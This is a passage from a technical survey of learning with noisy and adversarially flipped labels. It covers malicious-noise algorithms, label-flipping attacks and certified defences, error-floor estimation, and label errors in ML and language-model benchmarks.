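The oracle is also a strong assumption. Finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard in general, and *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) shows that even getting close to the best one is hard for Gaussian inputs if LWE is hard.

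Klivans and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm that needs no oracle. It works when low-degree polynomials approximate the clean rule well and the inputs come from a Gaussian or one of several other standard distributions. The algorithm updates a polynomial instead of a mix of candidates. A polynomial can take enormous values on a few corrupted inputs, so each round first filters out suspicious examples. Apart from a small initial loss, the filter removes at least as many corrupted examples as clean ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the proof for this version, which let the researchers drop a stronger assumption about the polynomials.

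For a single halfspace and Gaussian inputs with d features, the running time is about d^(1/ε²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. At ε = 0.1, the exponent is on the order of 100. Earlier efficient algorithms had error guarantees no better than 2η + ε, even in this basic case.

### Tossing the coins in advance

A company may not want a filter that treats two copies of the same message differently. If no single input is common, the learner can toss a coin once for each possible input and reuse the result. Suppose the ambiguous fifth of mail consists of 10,000 different, equally common messages. For any clean rule chosen before the tosses, the fixed results are wrong on about 5,000 of them, so the clean error is about 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.001.

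Blanc proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this conversion adds at most order √(p·ln(1/δ)) to the clean error, where p is the probability of the most common input. A short random seed can generate all the tosses, so the learner does not have to store one for every possible input. The conversion fails for the newsletter, where p = 0.2, because a single toss decides the label for a fifth of the data. Blanc considers such inputs a minor concern in practice, since a learner can memorize their labels. Memorizing works when the labels are mostly correct, but not when an adversary flips half of them.

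Klivans and colleagues divide the input space into regions of small probability, choose a random round's vote for each region instead of each input, and keep it. With the oracle-based algorithm, they also fix a random sample of the candidates that vote. For ε = δ = 0.05, no region may contain more than about 1 in 2,950 inputs. For Gaussian inputs, thin slices along one feature are enough. The same idea works for log-concave distributions scaled to have the same variance in every direction, and for uniformly random binary features if there are enough of them. In all these cases, the fixed classifier still has a clean error of at most η + ε.

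### What a margin buys against malicious noise

A wide margin does not lower these limits. If the newsletter is at (0, 1) and all other mail is at (1, 0) or (−1, 0), the weight vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 disagree only about the newsletter. Both have a margin of 0.71, but the adversary can still make the two rules indistinguishable.

A margin does allow efficient algorithms to tolerate some malicious noise without an oracle or a special input distribution. For a target clean error of ε, Kearns and Li's two-input example limits fixed predictions to a noise rate of ε/(1 + ε), and the Perceptron tolerates a rate of order εγ. By the earlier calculation, F corrupted examples can cause about F/γ mistakes on the others, so the share of mistakes is about η/γ, which is below ε only if η is below εγ. At ε = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, the Perceptron tolerates a noise rate of 0.1%, ignoring constants.

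Long and Servedio (2011), in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, raised the tolerable rate to order εγ√log(1/γ). They use a *smooth* booster, which never multiplies an example's weight by more than about 1/ε, so a noise rate of η can grow to at most about η/ε in the reweighted data. Boosting still works if the weak learner's advantage over guessing exceeds this amount. Earlier weak learners had an advantage of order γ, which gives a tolerable rate of order εγ.

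Their weak learner gets a larger advantage by taking the majority vote of about log(1/γ) random halfspaces, drawn without looking at the data. At γ = 0.01, this is about seven halfspaces, and the probability that all seven point within 90 degrees of the true direction is 1 in 128. When they do, each classifies any particular input correctly with probability at least 50.3%, and their majority does so with probability about 50.7%. The learner draws many such groups and keeps the one that does best on the reweighted examples. The adversary can't influence the random draws, so it can only interfere with the choice among the groups.

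Minimizing a convex loss cannot achieve the same improvement. Long and Servedio prove that for every decreasing convex loss and every sample size, there is a distribution with margin γ and an adversary with noise rate 16εγ for which the minimizer's clean error almost always exceeds ε. Adding a standard regularizer does not help. As under Massart noise, the likely cause is the influence of distant inputs. If the loss grows in proportion to distance, one corrupted example at distance 1 can outweigh about 1/γ clean ones at distance γ.

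The advantage over convex losses is mainly theoretical. At γ = 0.01, the factor √log(1/γ) is only between 2 and 3. The proof also covers only noise rates below about εγ√log(1/γ)/10,000, although Long and Servedio did not try to optimize the constants. With these constants, the guaranteed rate exceeds 16εγ only for extremely small margins.

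## Experiments with randomly and deliberately flipped labels

Many of the guarantees so far concern very large samples or worst-case data. Experiments measure how ordinary training methods perform on particular datasets, but a reported test error is hard to interpret without knowing whether some test labels were flipped too.

Suppose the input determines the clean label and the experimenter flips each training label with probability 0.10. If the experimenter also flips the test labels at this rate, no classifier can get a test error below 0.10, and a test error of 0.12 corresponds to a clean error of only 0.025. If the test labels stay clean, the lowest possible test error is zero, and 0.12 is a poor result.

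The nearest-neighbour rule, which fits every training label, gives a second reference value. With enough data, its clean error approaches η and its noisy error approaches 2η(1 − η). Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved the general version in 1967, in which the noisy error approaches the average of 2q(x)(1 − q(x)) for the noisy q. Nikolaou also gives the limit for a majority vote of k neighbours, which does not fit every label when k is above 1.

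| Classifier, at η = 0.10 | Error on noisy test labels | Error on clean test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0.10 | 0 |
| Vote of three nearest neighbours | 0.122 | 0.028 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.18 | 0.10 |

If a classifier fits all the flips and its noisy error is still near 0.10, the flips barely affect its predictions on new inputs. If its noisy error is near 0.18, it predicts flipped labels on new inputs about as often as they occur in the training data.

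### Simulations with more features than examples

Chatterji and Long tested the maximum-margin classifier on 100 training examples with between 100 and 3,000 features, each equal to +1 or −1. A relevant feature matches the clean label with probability 1/2 + γ, and the other features are coin tosses. Training and test labels both flip with probability 0.10. Each result is an average over 500 random datasets, and the classifier fitted every training label in every run. They ran three experiments:

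- With 50 relevant features and γ at 0.2 or 0.3, the test error first fell as the total number of features p grew, then slowly rose.
- With 500 features in total, the test error fell as the number of relevant ones grew from 100 to 500.
- With γ = 0.1 and a number of relevant features that grew with p, the test error stayed flat when that number was √p. It approached the lowest possible error when the number was p^0.55 or p^0.65.

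Irrelevant features don't affect the floor, because the best rule doesn't use them. The floor in the first experiment is therefore almost exactly 0.10 for every p, and the slow rise comes entirely from the learner.

The flat error curve in the third experiment is a worse result than it looks, because the lowest possible error halved as p grew from 100 to 3,000. The best rule in that experiment is a majority vote of the relevant features. At p = 100 only ten features are relevant and the vote is wrong about 27% of the time, so the error floor is about 0.31. At p = 3,000 there are 55 relevant features and the floor is about 0.15. With p^0.65 relevant features, or 182 at p = 3,000, the floor is close to 0.10, and the classifier approached it.

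Chatterji and Long's theorem does not cover these simulations. Even if its constant is ignored, the theorem requires about 46,000 features for 100 examples. They suspect that a better proof could lower this requirement.

The initial fall in the first experiment is part of a pattern called double descent. When p is close to the number of examples, a linear classifier can only just fit the flipped labels, and fitting them distorts its predictions everywhere. Nikolaou measured this with least squares on 512 examples. The noisy error was 0.034 above the floor with 64 features, which were too few to fit all the labels. It was 0.33 above the floor with 528 features and still 0.099 above it with 4,096, both of which were enough to fit them all. On images of digits with 20% injected noise, the test error at the peak was 0.88, close to the 0.90 expected from guessing among the ten classes. A small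 penalty on large weights removed the peak in the synthetic data.

Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, explain why a few features per example may not be enough. They consider two Gaussian clouds with labels flipped at random at rate ρ, and keep the number of features at a fixed multiple r of the number of examples. The clean error of the maximum-margin classifier then stays above a positive constant however much data there is. This constant shrinks quickly as features are added, roughly as exp(−cr/ρ) for a constant c. They also prove that gradient descent produces a much better classifier during its first pass over the data, with a clean error that goes to zero as the sample grows, but the proof doesn't give a rule for when to stop.

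### Early stopping in neural networks

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed that deep neural networks can fit completely random labels. The same year, Arpit and colleagues found that networks often learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorize individual examples. This suggested stopping training before memorization begins, and early stopping became a common defence against label noise.

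Wen and colleagues randomly flipped between 10% and 60% of the labels in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained ResNet18, a standard image network, for 200 passes over the data. As expected, validation accuracy rose, then fell as the network fitted the flipped labels, and the fall was steeper with more noise. They then fixed the noise at 20% and made a similar network up to four times as wide. The best accuracy during training hardly changed, but the final accuracy rose with width.

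They call overfitting benign if validation accuracy does not drop while the network fits more labels. This criterion compares the network with its own best earlier validation accuracy, so a network could meet it and still have an error rate far above the Bayes error floor.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found that stopping early brought no visible benefit for some networks. They trained on 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs from CIFAR10 with correct labels, plus 1,400 cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random, and tested on 2,000 new cats and dogs with correct labels. The networks had about 1, 10 or 100 parameters per training image and trained for 1,500 passes, with about 30 runs for each design.

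In small or shallow networks, the test error eventually rose as the networks fitted the cars' labels. The larger, deeper convolutional and residual networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting all of these labels, and their test error hardly rose afterwards.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová repeated the experiment with randomly labelled cats and dogs instead of cars, which makes about 10% of the training labels wrong. They did this because cars look nothing like cats or dogs, so a deep network might be able to memorize the cars without disturbing its other predictions. They saw the same pattern, and it also held for other loss functions and training schedules.

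Parameter count alone cannot explain why ResNet18 got worse in the earlier study. The network has about 11 million parameters, more than 200 for each of CIFAR10's 50,000 training images. The two studies also differ in the number of classes, the length of training and the learning rate schedule, and neither isolates the cause.

### When training to the end is best

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also analyse a case that they can solve exactly. The clean label depends on which side of a hyperplane the input lies, and a share ε of the training labels is random, so the flip rate is ε/2. The learner is a kernel machine, which works with similarities between inputs. When the number of dimensions is large and proportional to the number of examples, the matrix of similarities between training inputs behaves like the sum of two parts:

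- A linear part of strength μ₁² connects different inputs and carries the rule over to new ones.
- A second part of strength μ⋆² connects each training example only to itself. It can absorb that example's random label with no effect elsewhere, much as the extra dimensions do for the maximum-margin classifier.

Early stopping lowers the clean error exactly when

μ₁²/μ⋆² > 1/(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

The threshold is 1.06 when 10% of the labels are random, 0.69 at 20% and 0.19 at 50%. More noise therefore widens the range of kernels that need early stopping. The number of examples per dimension affects how much early stopping helps but not whether it helps. For the kernel examined in detail, the benefit is at most a few tenths of a percentage point over most of the plotted range.

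A kernel exactly at the threshold does best when trained to the end, so that it fits every label. Its clean error is then lower than that of any other kernel in the family trained without a penalty on large weights, at any stopping time. With the right penalty, a kernel above the threshold can match it.

This lowest error can still be high. With 10% random labels, their formula gives a clean error of about 25% at 1.5 training examples per dimension and 14% at five, although the Bayes error rate on clean labels is zero. They don't explain how deep networks come to behave like the best kernel.

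### Choosing between classifiers that fit every label

Nikolaou's experiments from November 2026 include several learners that get worse as they fit the noise. In the synthetic task where he compared the forest and the tree, labels flip with probability 0.2 on half the inputs and 0.1 on the rest, so the nearest-neighbour limit is 0.25. With 4,096 examples, the nearest-neighbour rule was still slightly above this limit, probably because the closest example did not always share the one informative feature. The noisy error of a network with 512 hidden units rose from 0.051 above the floor with 256 examples to 0.075 with 4,096. For gradient boosting, it rose from 0.011 above the floor after 15 rounds to 0.050 after 200.

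Boosting showed the same pattern on real data when Nikolaou flipped 20% of the labels. Its test error rose from a low of 0.101 to 0.144 on one breast cancer dataset and from 0.093 to 0.165 on another.

In a broader comparison, he used five real datasets, set aside 30% of each as a clean test set and flipped up to 30% of the training labels. He trained 19 versions of common learners 12 times each. Among those that fitted the noisy training labels, error on the clean test set ranged from 0.04 to 0.50, and training error did not help in choosing between them.

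Nikolaou's solution is to train copies of a learner on separate samples and compare their predictions on unlabelled inputs. If a learner repeats the flips it has memorized, copies trained on different flips will disagree. In the synthetic task, two nearest-neighbour classifiers disagreed on 29.5% of inputs, while two random forests disagreed on 1.4%. The forest is also much closer to the floor. Disagreement therefore indicates how far a learner's error is above the floor, but not the height of the floor itself, which is 0.15 here.

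Nikolaou tested this as a selection method in 225 cases, combining 15 real datasets, three patterns of flips and five random repetitions. In each case, each method chose among six learners using one noisy dataset. The table shows how much higher the chosen learner's clean error was, on average, than the best learner's.

| Method | Uniform flips | Flip rate depends on the class | All cases | Relative cost |
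|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out a fifth of the noisy data | 0.0083 | 0.0218 | 0.0136 | 1 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.0036 | 0.0100 | 0.0056 | 5 |
| Least variation between two halves | 0.0022 | 0.0121 | 0.0055 | 1.25 |

Comparing two halves did as well overall as cross-validation, with a quarter of the computation. It did slightly worse when labels in one class flipped more often than labels in the other. Such flips move the decision boundary of every copy of the classifier in the same direction, so the copies make the same wrong predictions.

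### Flips chosen to do damage

An adversary who knows the learner can choose label flips that do far more damage than the same number of random flips. Much of the early evidence concerns support vector machines (SVMs), which separate classes with a wide margin but allow some training examples to violate it, subject to a penalty. With a kernel, an SVM can produce curved boundaries. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov published a label-flipping attack on SVMs in 2011, and Xiao, Xiao and Eckert published another in 2012.

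*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) improved both attacks and added two more. Its experiments date from the mid-2010s. The attacker knows the training data and the algorithm, and flips only training labels. Finding the most damaging set of flips is NP-hard, so the attacks search for a good approximation. In a synthetic problem with 200 training examples, 20 chosen flips raised the clean error of a kernel SVM from 2.5% to 21.75%.

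They then took 500 training examples from each of five real datasets and flipped 20% of the labels. Deliberately chosen flips raised the clean error to almost 50%, about as bad as guessing. Random flips hardly reached 30%, and flipping the examples nearest to the boundary or farthest from it generally did no better.

In theory, a learner that makes the fewest training mistakes has a clean error of at most about 2η, which is 20% in the first experiment and 40% in the second. The SVMs exceeded both limits, but the limits assume plenty of data and a class of rules that contains the clean one, and an SVM minimizes a convex loss rather than the number of training mistakes. Flipping the farthest examples worked rather well against linear SVMs and poorly against kernel SVMs. This fits the earlier finding that distant inputs have too much influence on convex losses, since a kernel SVM's curved boundary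 can bend around a distant flip without moving elsewhere.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, study training spread over many computers. Each computer calculates a gradient from its own examples, and a server averages the gradients to update the model. The attacker controls a share k of the examples in each round and may flip a share b of their labels, so it can flip at most a share kb of all labels. For each example it controls, the attacker calculates how far each wrong label would turn the average gradient away from the honest direction, then flips the labels with the largest effect. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that, for multi-class logistic regression, this is the best choice for a single round by that measure, though it may not be the best over all of training.

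They tested the attack on CIFAR10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The attack generally reduced clean test accuracy more than random flips with the same budget, and even a 5% budget could do measurable damage. Access to more of the data often helped the attacker more than a higher flip rate. With a total budget of 5%, for example, flipping the most damaging tenth of the labels in half the data usually does more harm than flipping every label in a twentieth of it.

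Some servers use the median of the gradients, or drop the extreme values before averaging, to limit the influence of a dishonest computer. The attack still worked against both methods. In these tests, it did nearly as much damage as a well-known attack that sends false gradients directly.

This attacker sees the current model and chooses new flips in every round. The budget limits how many labels can be wrong in a given round, but the mislabeled examples can change between rounds. An attacker who flips 5% of a stored dataset once, before training starts, has much less power.

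### Predictions with a certificate

Some defences attach a guarantee to each prediction. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, start from a simple procedure. Flip each training label at random with probability q, train a classifier and record its prediction for a new input. Repeat this many times and predict the majority label. If p is the majority's share of the votes, then no change to r of the original training labels can alter the prediction, as long as

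r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))).

The guarantee works because, after many random flips, a training set in which the adversary has changed only a few labels looks almost the same as the original. The two sets must therefore produce similar votes, so if one gives a clear majority for a label, the other also gives a majority for that label.

With q = 0.4, a 90% majority guarantees the prediction against 6 flips and a 99% majority against 19. With q = 0.1, even a 99% majority doesn't guarantee it against one flip. Raising q hides more of the adversary's changes, but it also makes the training labels noisier and the majorities smaller.

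The guarantee can be very conservative. Suppose users have marked 1,000 copies of a newsletter as spam, and the learner follows the majority of the marks. An adversary would have to flip about 500 marks to change the prediction, but at q = 0.4 the formula guarantees the prediction against only about 130 flips.

Training thousands of classifiers would be slow, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use linear least squares. Its output is a weighted sum of the training labels, which lets them calculate a lower limit on p directly. This guarantee is certain, whereas one from a finite number of random runs would hold only with high probability.

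On Dogfish, a task of telling photographs of dogs from photographs of fish, the method kept a certified accuracy of 81.3% against an adversary who could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%. This adversary may choose a new set of flips for every test image, which makes it much stronger than one who must choose a single set for all of them. The defence lowers accuracy when there is no attack. In telling the digit 1 from the digit 7, it was 94.5% accurate, compared with 99.1% for the undefended classifier.

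A prediction that stays the same when labels are flipped can still be wrong. A spam filter that lets every message through does so however many labels the adversary flips. Its predictions can therefore be certified against any number of flips, yet it misses all the spam. If at most r labels are wrong, a certificate for r flips shows that training on clean labels would have given the same prediction, but a classifier trained on clean labels also makes mistakes.

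In *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, Blum and Saless (2025) distinguish such stability certificates from correctness certificates. Levine and Feizi (2021) obtain another stability certificate by dividing the training data into parts and training a classifier on each. A flipped label affects only one classifier, so if 80 of 100 classifiers agree, 29 flips cannot change the majority.

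Balcan and colleagues proposed a certificate in 2022 that guarantees a prediction is right if the clean rule belongs to a given class and the adversary has corrupted at most b examples. With a very flexible class, the certificate is useless because some rules will fit all the training labels and still give different predictions for the new input, so the learner has to abstain.

Blum and Saless solve this problem by also measuring how complex each rule is. Their learner finds the simplest rule that makes at most b mistakes on the training labels and uses it to predict. It then looks for the simplest rival, a rule that also makes at most b mistakes but gives the new input the other label. If the clean rule is simpler than this rival, the prediction must be correct. Their adversary adds false examples, but the argument also works for flips, because the clean rule makes at most b mistakes when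 at most b labels are wrong. Searching for a rival can be slow because the learner must generally do it again for every new input. Blum and Saless give faster methods for some special cases.

Suppose 100 training messages are sorted by their number of links. The first 50 are labeled "legitimate" and the last 50 "spam", and at most three labels are wrong. The simplest rule switches once, from legitimate to spam, in the middle. If a new message falls between the 20th and the 21st, any one-switch rule that classifies it as spam disagrees with at least 30 labels. The simplest rule that classifies it as spam and stays within the three allowed errors adds a narrow band of spam around it, which takes three switches. The message is therefore certainly legitimate if the rule behind the correct labels has fewer than three switches. If the new message falls between the 48th and the 49th, moving the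 single switch to just before it creates only two disagreements, so the learner has to abstain.

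## Estimating the error floor of real datasets

Experimenters who flip labels at random know roughly how much they have raised the floor, but nobody knows the floor of a real dataset. A model's error on new data gives only an upper limit. If a spam filter disagrees with 12% of users' marks on new mail, the floor may be 12%, in which case no other filter can do better, or it may be 2%, and the filter has missed a pattern that a better one would find. Training error can't distinguish these cases, because it is zero for any classifier that interpolates.

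### Bounds from the nearest-neighbour rule

Cover and Hart's 1967 result gives a lower limit as well. Let N be the noisy error of the nearest-neighbour rule with unlimited data. For C classes, the inequality that Renggli and colleagues use is

N ≥ floor ≥ N / (1 + √(1 − C·N/(C − 1))).

Suppose N = 0.18 with two classes. The square root is 0.8, so the floor is at least 0.18/1.8 = 0.10. With ten classes it would be at least 0.095.

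The floor can lie at either end of this range. If every mark flips with probability 0.10 and the clean labels are certain, N is 0.18 and the floor is 0.10. If 36% of the marks are coin tosses and the rest are certain, N and the floor are both 0.18.

A finite sample usually makes the estimate too high, because the nearest training example may be quite different from the new input. The number of examples needed to remove this overestimate can grow exponentially with the number of features. Renggli and colleagues therefore convert the inputs into embeddings, the internal representations of pretrained networks. An embedding may discard useful information, which can only raise the floor, so they calculate the lower limit for each of many embeddings and report the smallest.

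Distant neighbours and information lost in the embedding raise this estimate, while the formula lowers it by returning a lower limit. The smallest value across embeddings is the best choice as long as the upward errors are at least as large as the downward error for every embedding. Renggli and colleagues ran experiments that suggest this condition holds for noise levels below about 80%. They warn against putting another classifier's error, such as that of logistic regression, into the same formula, because the result can easily fall far below the floor.

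Cherubin (2017), in *Bayes, not Naïve*, estimates a lower limit on the error of an eavesdropper who uses encrypted traffic to identify which of a known set of web pages someone is loading. The limit was about 6% without a special defence and 69% with the strongest defence tested. It applies to any classifier that uses the chosen features of the traffic, but an eavesdropper who finds better features could beat it.

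### Flip rates that differ between classes

Researchers can test an estimator by adding label noise. Renggli and colleagues' FeeBee framework replaces a growing share of labels with random ones and checks whether the estimate follows the known change in the floor. The nearest-neighbour estimator did at least as well as all the others they compared.

Real annotators confuse some classes more than others. Suppose the flips depend only on the clean class, and the likeliest label at each input stays the likeliest after flipping. Renggli and colleagues prove that the floor then becomes

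R* + E[ρ(b) · p(b|x)] − E[Σ t(c→b) · p(c|x)].

Here b is the most likely clean class at x, ρ(b) is the probability that a label of class b flips, and t(c→b) is the probability that a label of class c flips to b. The sum is over all classes c other than b.

Suppose a message is personal with probability 0.80, promotional with probability 0.15 and an invoice with probability 0.05. Annotators mislabel 10% of personal messages and mark 20% of promotional ones as personal. Predicting "personal" has an error of 0.20 against the true labels. The flips make this prediction wrong in another 8% of cases and right in another 3%, so its error against the annotators' labels is 0.25.

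In one version of CIFAR10 with real annotators' mistakes, 9% of the labels are wrong, but the rate ranges from 3% to 17% across classes. The best model's error on the original labels was 0.63%, so the clean floor is close to zero and the noisy floor is near 9% by the formula. From the lowest and highest class rates alone, we could conclude only that the noisy floor is between about 3% and 18%.

### Averaging several annotators' labels

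The floor for two classes is the average of min(q, 1 − q), so anyone who knows q for a random sample of items can estimate the floor without seeing the items. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) proves that this estimate is unbiased. With 10,000 items, it is within 0.7 percentage points of the floor with probability at least 95%. A hospital could estimate the floor for a diagnosis from its doctors' stated confidence, without storing any patient data.

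In practice, q usually has to be estimated from the labels of a few annotators. If four out of five mark a message as spam, the estimate of q is 0.8 and the message contributes 0.2 to the average. This method underestimates the floor because a small group often agrees by chance on an ambiguous item. With only one label per item, every item looks certain and the estimated floor is zero.

| Annotators per item | Average estimate when q = 0.8 | Average estimate when q = 0.6 |
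|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.240 |
| 5 | 0.186 | 0.298 |
| 10 | 0.199 | 0.353 |
| 50 | 0.200 | 0.395 |
| True floor | 0.200 | 0.400 |

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that with m annotators the estimate is never too high on average. It is too low by at most the average over items of the smaller of

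q(1 − q)/(|2q − 1|m) and √(π/(2m)).

If the clean labels are certain and each label flips with probability at most η (the Massart cap), the bias with m annotators is at most η(1 − η)/((1 − 2η)m). For five annotators and a cap of 0.10, this bound is 0.0225. If every label flips at the 0.10 rate, the average estimate is 0.098, close to the true 0.10. Items with q near 1/2 need far more annotators because their bound falls only as 1/√m.

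Ishida and colleagues remove the bias by averaging, across items, the share of annotators who chose the less likely label. This estimate is unbiased even with one annotator per item, but it requires the Bayes classifier's prediction (the more likely label) for every item.

The estimate can also be too high if annotators work under worse conditions than the people who made the original labels. CIFAR-10H contains about 50 new labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. Ishida and colleagues split the ten classes into two groups in four different ways, and each time a Vision Transformer had a test error below the estimated floor. The model also stayed below the estimate on a fresh test set, so overlap between training and test images did not explain the result.

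The likely cause is image size. The original labels came from searches for full-size images, while the new annotators saw versions shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels and were less certain. When Ishida and colleagues scored the model against labels drawn from the new annotators, its error rose to the estimated floor or slightly above it. So the estimate was reasonable only for the new labels.

The same mismatch undermines one of Ushio and colleagues' figures. They calculate that the bias on CIFAR-10H is at most 0.003, assuming the floor is no higher than the Vision Transformer's error of 0.0005. But that error was measured against the original CIFAR-10 labels, and the estimated floor for the CIFAR-10H labels is higher.

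Ushio and colleagues correct for such mismatches with isotonic calibration, which uses one original label per item. They sort the items by the annotators' estimates of q and find the nondecreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the original labels. If the annotators rank the items correctly, the resulting estimate converges to the floor even if their estimates of q are wrong. Isotonic calibration was among the most accurate methods in most of their FeeBee tests.

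Perfectly calibrated probabilities can still overestimate the error floor. Suppose half of all mail is spam and anyone can recognise it. Giving every message a 50% probability of being spam is perfectly calibrated, but it gives an estimated floor of 0.5 when the true floor is zero.

This also affects how to read Ishida and colleagues' estimates for ICLR, a machine learning conference. For the 2017 to 2023 conferences, they estimated a floor of 6.8% to 9.6% for predicting whether a paper would be accepted. They calculated the acceptance probabilities only from the reviewers' scores and stated confidence, so the floor could be lower for someone who also read the reviews.

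### Wrong labels and ambiguous items

Relabelling fixes the mistake when a photograph of a cat has the label "dog". But when a photograph shows both a cat and a dog, either label is defensible, and a second annotator may choose the other one. An audit that counts both cases as errors overstates how much relabelling can achieve.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, made this distinction in an early audit of ten widely used datasets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers checked each one, or a sample in the largest datasets. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The workers found 2,916 errors among 50,000 labels in the ImageNet photograph collection, but agreed on a different label for only 1,428 of them. For the rest, they said that both suggested labels applied or that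 neither did, or they could not agree.

Later work found more errors because people checked every image, not just the flagged ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that 11.1% of the same ImageNet labels are wrong according to one complete relabelling and 15.7% according to another. The two relabellings agree on only 86% of images about whether the label is right. Another 30% of images have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so they may be ambiguous in a test that accepts only one answer.

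Label errors are much more common among the items that models get wrong. Guo found that 66 classifiers all failed on 1,892 of the images, and 61% of those with a clear verdict had wrong labels. About a fifth of all mislabelled images were in this group, compared with less than 2% of correctly labelled ones. Benchmark builders who keep only the items that current models get wrong therefore also collect label errors.

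Audits of language-model benchmarks find widely varying error rates:

- *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, cites a 2025 estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, contain errors. Its own audit removed 5.3% of the items in a set of Arabic benchmarks, with rates from 0.6% to 18.2%.
- *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found annotation errors in about 42% of the items it checked in two datasets for translating English into formal logic. Correcting them raised models' accuracy by 11 to 23 percentage points.
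- Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the 2,500 expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 as they were, repaired 1,143 and could not settle 689. Models' scores rose by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

Some of the 1,143 repaired questions had a faulty explanation but a correct answer, so not all of them affect scores. The 689 unsettled questions are not all ambiguous either, since some only need a specialist the reviewers did not have.

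Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for questions that stronger models get "wrong" more often than weaker ones do. Using 114 models' answers to about 21,000 questions, they fit two curves to each question. In one, the probability of matching the official answer approaches 1 as ability rises, and in the other it approaches 0. If the second fits better, the official answer is suspect. An AI judge considered 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions mislabelled. Many errors had come unchanged from older datasets, and some questions had no single best answer.

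### Scores above the supposed ceiling

In SWE-Bench Pro, models make changes to software that are graded by automatic tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, which is more than the roughly 70% that would be possible if models failed every broken task.

Part of the explanation is that some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Other tasks require details that the instructions leave out, but a model may still guess them.

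A model may also have seen the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which an earlier model had often failed. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, which suggests a ceiling near 84%. The best score was below that, at 80.9%, but GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. When prompted, several models could reproduce parts of the original solutions from memory.

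A model can also score high without leaked answers by learning a pattern in the label errors, as a spam filter can when users mark every newsletter as spam. Northcutt and colleagues saw signs of this on ImageNet. On items with correctable errors, larger networks matched the wrong label more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected label less often. Correcting the errors did not change the models' overall ranking, but it would have if mislabelled items had been somewhat more common.

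A model's agreement with known label errors can reveal a problem that its overall score does not. Land and Bikel found that one high-scoring model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, chose the official answer on 78% of the mislabelled items, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on overlapping data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but we cannot tell which from its answers alone.

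A score slightly above the ceiling may also be due to chance. With 1,000 test items and a floor of 0.10, the Bayes classifier's measured error has a standard deviation of almost 0.01, so it will sometimes be as low as 0.08.

### Human preferences between two answers

Skywork-Reward is a reward model, which scores a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Developers train reward models on pairs of answers for which a person has chosen the one they prefer. In the standard Bradley-Terry model, each answer has a quality r, and a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

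1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

A "flip" means choosing the lower-quality answer. Its probability is 12% when the qualities differ by 2, 27% when they differ by 1, and 50% when they are equal. The flip rate depends on the difference in quality, as in Massart generalized linear models, and no upper bound below 1/2 holds for every pair.

These flips also help show how much better one answer is than the other. If people always chose the better answer, their choices would show only which one was better.

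Annotator agreement bounds the error floor. Two people who judge the same pair independently disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), the same expression as for the nearest-neighbour rule. If this probability averages D over all pairs, the floor lies between (1 − √(1 − 2D))/2 and D.

Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the people who labelled training data for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The disagreement rate D is then 0.274, and the floor is between 0.164 and 0.274. A reward model could be expected to predict an individual labeller's choice at most 83.6% of the time, and only if every pair were equally difficult. If labellers were evenly split on some pairs and unanimous on the rest, the limit would be 72.6%.

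This calculation assumes that the labellers have similar tastes and that the model's input does not identify who labelled each pair. A model can also score higher against the majority choice of many labellers, because a majority vote removes much of the random disagreement.

Relabelling can correct careless choices, but their number is hard to estimate. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged as suspicious 450 of the 8,552 test pairs in HH-RLHF, a public set of preferences about how helpful and harmless answers are. One AI judge confirmed 191 of them as errors, at least two of three judges agreed on 118, and all three agreed on only 38. Land and Bikel suggest that pairs of nearly equal answers can still be useful for training, where the noise averages out over many examples, but consider them poor test items because a benchmark treats each recorded choice as correct.
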